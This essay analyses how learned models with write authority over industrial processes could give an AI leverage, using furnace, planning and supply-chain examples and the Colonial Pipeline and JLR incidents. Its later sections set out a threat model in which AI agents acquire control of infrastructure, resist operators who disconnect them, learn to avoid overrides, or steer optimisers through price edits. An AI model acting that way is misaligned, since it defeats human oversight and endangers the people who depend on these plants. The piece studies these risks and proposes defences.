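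An optimiser that raises the demand rate is especially hard to classify. On a district-heating boiler with a working interlock, its mistakes usually cause a shutdown, which supports excluding it from the definition. But if it raises demands from one every ten years to one a year, it makes the unprotected event ten times as likely, which supports including it. The Commission's examples suggest exclusion when a separate system handles safety. An owner who accepts that reading still has reason to watch the boiler's trip log, because a rise in trips would show that the optimiser was reducing the safety margin.

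## What reach at each level implies for an AI's leverage

A model's reach is the set of physical quantities and sites that its writes can affect. In a furnace with a working interlock, how much harm someone who controls the model could still do depends on that reach. Leverage is how far someone with write authority could change outcomes that other people care about before somebody stops them.

### What reach consists of

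Reach has six parts: the quantities a write affects, the size of change the limits allow, how fast the change takes effect, how long it lasts before someone notices, whether anyone can undo it, and how many sites it covers.

A model affects more quantities than the ones it has permission to write to. Raising a furnace's outlet setpoint also changes fuel use, coke build-up in the tubes and separation in the downstream column, none of which the model can write to directly.

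People can take much longer to notice a fault than the speed of the instruments suggests. S&P Global, reporting on a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, says a monitoring system failed to alert the operator to an oil leak in the Gulf in 2023 for more than 11 hours. That delay and the control room's slow response let more oil escape. S&P Global's account doesn't mention a learned model, but noticing a model's mistakes would depend on the same kind of alarms. In the earlier example of a reservoir pump that stops by mistake, the town would run out of water after seven and a half hours, before an alarm that slow went off.

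Undoing a write is often easier than undoing its effects. An operator can return the furnace to 350 °C within minutes. The refinery can usually reprocess diesel that fails its specification, at a cost, but the coke stays in the tubes until someone cleans them.

### A furnace setpoint and a production plan

Suppose a supervisory model can raise one furnace's setpoint by 5 °C, which takes ten minutes under the move limit described earlier. The furnace then needs about 5% more heat. If it normally burns 2.1 tonnes of gas an hour, it will burn about 2.5 tonnes more a day.

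Now suppose that planning software may vary output by 10% at five plants, each making 1,000 tonnes a day. It can shift

0.10 × 1,000 × 5 = 500 tonnes a day

Converting degrees and tonnes to dollars makes them comparable. If gas costs $500 a tonne, the furnace model can waste about $1,260 of gas a day. If each tonne of product earns $50, the planning software can cost the company $25,000 a day by cutting output, or about 20 times as much.

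The plan takes longer to have any effect. Say it needs seven days to pass through the schedulers and shift supervisors, and head office corrects it on day 30. The five plants lose 500 tonnes of output a day for 23 days, or 11,500 tonnes, worth $575,000. But if someone objects on day three and head office withdraws the plan, the plants lose nothing. Nobody has a similar chance to stop a change to the furnace's setpoint.

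A plan that covers more plants also passes more people who might object. If each plant's scheduler has a 30% chance of questioning the order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

If one scheduler objected, head office would probably check the other four plants. But a 10% cut may look like an ordinary response to weak demand, in which case all five schedulers are likely to accept it for the same reason.

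Cutting output is also easier than raising it, which requires spare capacity and raw materials. The software could move 200 tonnes a day of output from two plants to two others without changing the company's total. A manager who checked only that total would see nothing wrong, while customers of the first two plants waited for deliveries.

### The levels compared

The table extends this comparison to the kinds of write described so far. Its entries are rough estimates, except where they draw on documented cases, and a particular plant could differ greatly.

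| Write | Quantities affected | Limit on size | Speed | Time until noticed | Undoing it | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: valve position or reject gate | One actuator and whatever it feeds | Actuator limits | Milliseconds to minutes | Seconds with a suitable alarm, otherwise the next laboratory test | The valve moves back at once; spoiled product may be lost | One machine |
| Level 2: setpoint | One unit, sometimes with hundreds of variables | Clamps and move limits | Minutes to hours | Minutes for a large move, perhaps weeks for one inside the clamps | Usually within hours, except for product already made | One unit, or several buildings through a cloud service |
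| Level 2: switching command | A pump, pipeline valve or breaker | On or off, subject to set conditions | Almost immediate | At once if customers lose supply, hours if a tank is emptying | Minutes, or longer if staff must visit | One remote site per command |
| Level 3: schedule, recipe or dispatch | One site's products and waiting times | Recipe limits and machine capacity | Seconds to days | A shift to several weeks | Easy until the batch starts | One site |
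| Levels 4 and 5: production plan or purchase | Output, stock and spending | Approval limits, capacity and contracts | Days to months | Days to months | Easy until plants or suppliers act | All the company's sites, and its suppliers |
| Model update at any level | Whatever the model can write | Each site's own limits | The next maintenance window | Days to months | Engineers reinstall the old version | Every site that accepts the update |

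Changes made at higher levels generally reach more sites and take longer to have an effect. Switching commands and model updates are the main exceptions. A Level 2 command that opens a breaker can cut power to a district at once, and an update to a Level 1 valve model can affect as many sites as a company's production plan does.

The hierarchy limits each controller's authority, so errors in one unit's controller usually stay local. The planning levels have broad scope because they coordinate plants, and they depend on slow execution and human judgement to catch mistakes. Automating the steps between planning and plant control would remove some of that protection, even if the planning software stayed the same.

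### The argument for leverage

The argument that AI systems could gain leverage through industrial control has five premises:

1. Learned models hold write authority over industrial processes.
2. That authority moves things of consequence.
3. Limits, safety systems and operators do not cancel it.
4. It adds up across sites through shared suppliers, models or updates.
5. The model, and not only its owner or supplier, could use it for ends of its own.

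Without the last premise, the argument is still a reason to worry about suppliers, intruders and careless owners, but not about the AI system as an actor.

### Which models hold write authority

Learned models have had write authority for decades, first in predictive controllers and more recently in systems such as those at ENEOS Materials and Micron.

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that "learned model" means a valve controller in the argument's first premise and a far more general system in its last. Nearly all the models with documented authority are narrow ones that read temperatures or lists of jobs and return a few numbers. People who worry about AI with goals of its own usually have in mind something closer to a language-model agent, and the documented industrial agents of that kind mostly handle paperwork, draft code or run laboratory equipment.

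This objection is right about the present evidence, but a company that has built the connection, limits and approval rules for a narrow optimiser can later use them to give a more general model the same authority. CISA and ASD's ACSC also expect suppliers to offer increasingly sophisticated "intelligent devices" with AI capabilities for engineering and modifying control. The first premise is therefore well established for narrow models but mostly a forecast for general ones.

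### Whether the changes matter

Engineers choose a model's limits so that every permitted value is acceptable. On the furnace, a shift of the full 5 °C would cost about $460,000 in gas if it lasted a year. The refinery's managers would care about that loss, but hardly anyone outside the company would, and the managers could end it by switching the controller to automatic. Causing a loss gives someone leverage only if the victim has no easier way to end it than giving in, so most individual setpoints provide very little.

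However, the range of acceptable values is a judgement about a working plant, and owners use optimisers to run closer to their limits because that is more profitable. A shift that was harmless with a wide margin can then push the product out of specification. Other processes also affect people who have no control over the equipment. A gas plant that circulates too little amine sends more hydrogen sulphide to its customers, and a water company's customers can't switch a faulty pump scheduler to manual.

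The second premise therefore holds for some writes and fails for many others. A count of learned controllers is a poor measure of leverage unless it also records what each one can change and who would be harmed. For example, two hundred models that each slightly adjust the steam to a column may matter less to the public than one model that can open a breaker.

### What limits and operators leave

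Defenders of current practice can point to clamps, interlocks and operators, which protect a plant in different ways. A model would have to get past all of them to cause a disaster.

Most of the remaining leverage is over outcomes that these layers were not designed to prevent. The clamp allows the furnace to run 5 °C too hot, the interlock does not trip because the oil is far below the trip temperature, and the operator sees a setpoint within its normal range. The refinery wastes $1,260 a day even though all three safeguards are working as intended.

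Halving the range to 2.5 °C would halve the possible waste, but it would also limit the improvements that an optimiser could make when working as intended. Google accepted a similar trade-off when it restricted its cooling system. An owner can tighten the limits until a model has almost no leverage, but will usually stop well before that because the model would no longer be worth running.

Operators protect best against bad decisions that look unusual. They would quickly question a furnace target of 400 °C, but a production plan that is 10% too low would seem reasonable to most of them, and interlocks don't check plans. The third premise is therefore stronger for planning and scheduling than for local control. Some plants may still be protected, because a company that reviews each plan against an independent forecast could catch the error before any plant acted on it.

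### Correlated control across sites

When separate plants make unrelated errors, many of the errors cancel. Suppose 100 furnaces each burn either 2.5 tonnes of gas a day too much or 2.5 tonnes too little, at random. Their combined error is typically about

2.5 × √100 = 25 tonnes a day

If a shared fault makes all 100 err in the same direction, it is

2.5 × 100 = 250 tonnes a day

The model at each site has no more authority than before, but the total is ten times as large.

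Coordinated changes can also exceed reserves that would cover a cut at any single plant. In the earlier example, five plants each make 1,000 tonnes a day. If other producers can supply an extra 200 tonnes a day, they can replace the 100 tonnes lost when one plant cuts its output by 10%, and customers notice little. But if all five plants cut by 10%, customers are 300 tonnes short every day. Someone who could decide when the cuts happen would have leverage over those customers and perhaps over prices.

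The premise depends on how much the sites share. Imubit, for example, trains each controller on one plant's records. A flaw in one refinery's policy may therefore not exist in another's, and a supplier can't simply load the same weights everywhere.

But plants whose models have different weights may still share some of the software around them. The program that sends setpoints, the update service and the cloud platform can be the same for every customer, and a fault in any of them could affect many controllers at once. Google's 2018 system, which controlled cooling in several data centres from the cloud, was a small documented case of such centralisation.

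Language models are more uniform than process controllers because thousands of engineers may use the same weights. If engineers at many factories asked GPT-4o for a shift register, they could all receive the same faulty code and load it into their PLCs. Each program would fail only when conditions at its factory triggered the fault, so they wouldn't all fail at the same moment. But anyone who knew about the flaw could look for it at every factory that used the code.

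CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of a different kind of common cause, in which a supplier based abroad may have to obey its government even when this conflicts with its customers' interests. A government could in principle order a supplier to withhold an update or change a model, which would affect every customer the supplier could reach. The agencies tell owners to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Owners could compare these lists to learn which of their sites depend on the same supplier.

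Companies can also stagger updates. If the 100 furnaces receive a new version in ten groups of ten, a week apart, and engineers find a fault in it within the first week, the fault affects ten furnaces instead of 100. This works only for faults that appear quickly. Staggering also delays the repair of a known weakness, since the last group gets the update nine weeks after the first.

No documented industrial case shows that a single model or update moved many companies' plants in the same harmful direction. This is plausible for shared cloud services and language models, but less so for controllers that engineers fit separately to each plant and run on site.

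### Whose ends the model would serve

A furnace policy receives perhaps a dozen readings and returns a setpoint. Its training rewarded accurate temperatures and low fuel use. Nothing in those readings describes the company, the other furnaces or the engineer who might replace the policy, so it doesn't represent aims beyond its reward and can't plan to gain influence. If it wastes fuel, the likely causes are a bad reward, poor data or unfamiliar conditions.

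For a narrow controller, the leverage may belong to whoever updates it. Without having to persuade the model of anything, a supplier can change its weights, a plant engineer can widen its clamps, and a planner can edit the prices it uses. An intruder who gained any of these permissions would gain the same leverage.

A narrow policy could conceivably resist control without understanding what control is. Suppose engineers gave the furnace policy a reward for every hour it stayed in closed loop and let it keep learning on the plant. Training might favour the small, frequent moves that operators seldom override, even if those moves used more fuel. The policy would have learned to avoid interruption much as it learned to avoid cold oil. This requires both an unwise reward and continued learning, so engineers can prevent it by leaving operators' interventions out of the reward.

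The question is harder for general models such as language models, which can describe organisations, write plans and reason about their own replacement because their training text covers all of these. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to acquire resources and to keep people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Control of a power grid or a chain of refineries would be one such resource.

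Sceptics reply that the argument applies to systems with long-term goals, which a model trained to finish assigned tasks may not have. But an assigned task can last a long time, such as keeping five plants on plan for a year. If an operator disconnected an optimiser during that year, the agent might treat the operator as an obstacle and look for a way to reconnect the optimiser. Whether the agent would do so depends on its training and on how clearly its instructions give operators the final word. Evidence on this has to come from tests of the general models, because refinery controllers can't provide it.

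An AI could also gain leverage through a valve controller that has no aims of its own. For example, a language-model agent in the planning office could have permission to edit product prices in an optimiser. If it set the value of diesel too high, the optimiser would push every column it controls towards the upper limit for diesel. The optimiser would be working as designed, but its authority over the equipment would serve the agent's aim.

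This combination answers the objection that the argument uses "learned model" in two senses, but it needs new evidence that an agent can change prices, rewards, limits or weights in a working plant without human approval. Public accounts of the agents described earlier don't provide that evidence.

The fifth premise is the weakest for the systems that hold most of the documented authority today. Companies can keep it weak by separating permissions, because an agent that writes production plans doesn't also need an account that changes an optimiser's prices or limits.

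### Dependence as a second source of leverage

A plant's dependence on a model can also create leverage, even if the model never makes a harmful write. A supplier could end the licence or raise its price. An owner who knew the model misbehaved might keep it running because stopping it would cost too much.

The loss depends on the fallback:

loss = (daily profit with the model − daily profit on the fallback) × days until a replacement works

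The better controller on the diesel column earned an extra $550,000 a year. If that controller disappears, the refinery returns to its old target of 355 °C and loses about $1,500 a day. If a replacement takes 18 months, as the first closed-loop run at Yokkaichi did, the loss totals $825,000. The supplier has leverage only up to that amount, because the refinery's managers would have no financial reason to pay more to keep the controller.

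At 1,000 tonnes a day and $50 a tonne, a plant with no working fallback loses $50,000 each day it is shut down. After 17 days it has lost more than the refinery would in 18 months. Two plants could run the same model with the same write authority and depend on it to very different degrees.

A plant can become more dependent on a model without anyone deciding that it should. Operators lose practice, and the company may not replace those who retire. Other programs may start to use the model's output. In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to keep an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them. They also want plants to work out in advance how to bypass or replace an AI system, and to include those steps in their safety and incident procedures.

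Office work can come to depend on AI in the same way. Lemvigh‑Müller's agents read roughly 105,000 unstructured order confirmations a year, or about 420 each working day. At three minutes each, people would need 21 hours a day to do this, which is about three full-time jobs. The wholesaler could take the work back if it still had the staff, but this would be much harder if it had reassigned them and they had forgotten the procedure.

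Regular practice is the most direct remedy. If the refinery ran its diesel column without the optimiser for one week every quarter, it would give up about $42,000 a year. In return, the operators would stay in practice and the managers would know how much the optimiser earns. The alternate-day trials in commercial buildings provided such practice as a side effect. For a process that is dangerous to run by hand, engineers could practise on a simulator instead, though they would learn less about whether the real fallback works.

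Critics can object that every plant already depends on things it can't easily replace, such as electricity and spare parts, and that learned models add little to that dependence. The objection is fair when the model's fallback is a well-tuned conventional controller, but less convincing when the model does a job that conventional automation never managed, as at Yokkaichi.

Two large incidents show that a company can lose production when its business systems fail. Both were criminal or suspected criminal attacks on ordinary computers, and neither depended on a learned model.

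### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the US Gulf Coast to the East Coast. In May 2021, ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, struck the company's business computers. Colonial shut down the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the company paid the attackers $4.4 million.

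The pipeline's controllers could presumably still open valves and run pumps. The company stopped because it couldn't be sure how far the attack had gone. It also needed its business systems to track whose fuel it was carrying and bill for it, so it would have had problems even if it had known the controllers were safe.

A year later, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a civil penalty of about $1 million. According to JD Supra, the regulator alleged that Colonial had not adequately planned and prepared for manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national effects of the outage. A company with working pumps and staff who know how to run them may still need days to restart by hand if nobody has rehearsed it.

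The ransom is a rough lower bound on what Colonial's managers thought a faster recovery was worth. It doesn't measure the harm to drivers, airlines and fuel retailers, who had no part in the decision to pay.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had a longer stoppage. *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025) reports that an attack in late August 2025 forced JLR to shut down its IT and halted production worldwide. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident* reports that an email early on a Monday morning told staff at the Halewood plant, near Liverpool, not to come to work. The company said the incident had affected its global IT systems.

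Like Colonial, JLR chose to stop. In its results for the quarter to September, JLR (2025) refers to stoppages that it "initiated" after the incident. It restored commercial systems first. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 25 September, lists invoicing, the spare parts distribution centre, and the financial system for selling vehicles to dealers. On 7 October, JLR (2025) announced that its engine plant in Wolverhampton would reopen the next day, with the car plants at Nitra in Slovakia and Solihull in England to follow shortly. It also offered to pay suppliers early to help their cash flow. Production returned to normal levels only by mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

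*Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) puts the usual output of the company's British plants at about 1,000 cars a day. At that rate, five working weeks of output is about 25,000 cars. For the September quarter, JLR reported a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, and a further £238 million of exceptional items. Full-year revenue fell by 20.9% to £22.9 billion. JLR (2026) attributes the lower sales volumes to the stoppage, US tariffs, trouble in the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the attack explains only part of the fall.

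The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses cyber incidents, estimated that the cyberattack on JLR cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Most of the cost came from lost manufacturing at JLR and its suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion*. The estimate relies on public information, not confirmed figures from JLR. Wells gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and reports that the cost could be higher if the attack significantly affected operational technology. The public accounts show that losing business systems was enough for JLR to stop production, but they don't rule out that the attackers reached a controller.

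National statistics give an independent sense of the scale of the stoppage. ONS, the UK's official statistics office, found that motor-vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. GDP fell by 0.1%, so the rest of the economy grew slightly. ONS also reported that vehicle manufacturing was down 17.7% over the three months to October. These figures cover the whole industry, but ONS quotes the motor trade association, which named the stoppage at "a major manufacturer" as a cause.

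Mustard's rule that a plant must keep running without the levels above it doesn't cover how long the business can continue. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes a day and has 5,000 tonnes of empty tank space can run for five days without the system that arranges deliveries. A car factory that receives parts several times a day may run out of them within hours, even though its robots could still weld.

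Losing a learned model would usually do much less harm than these attacks did. If a demand forecaster inside an ERP system stopped, the company could return to a simple reorder rule, and invoicing and deliveries would continue. The effects of the two incidents are therefore roughly an upper limit on the leverage from withdrawing business AI. A company would approach that limit only if agents had taken over so many of the steps between an order and a delivery that nobody could do them by hand.

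JLR's stoppage also led the UK government to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan for the company. In SC Media UK's *UK watchdog raises concerns over Jaguar Land Rover's cyber bailout*, Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, calls the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because ministers had no clear criteria for intervening. If thousands of firms came to depend on one AI supplier, ministers would face the same problem when that supplier failed or threatened to withdraw. Without criteria agreed beforehand, the supplier could bargain from a strong position.
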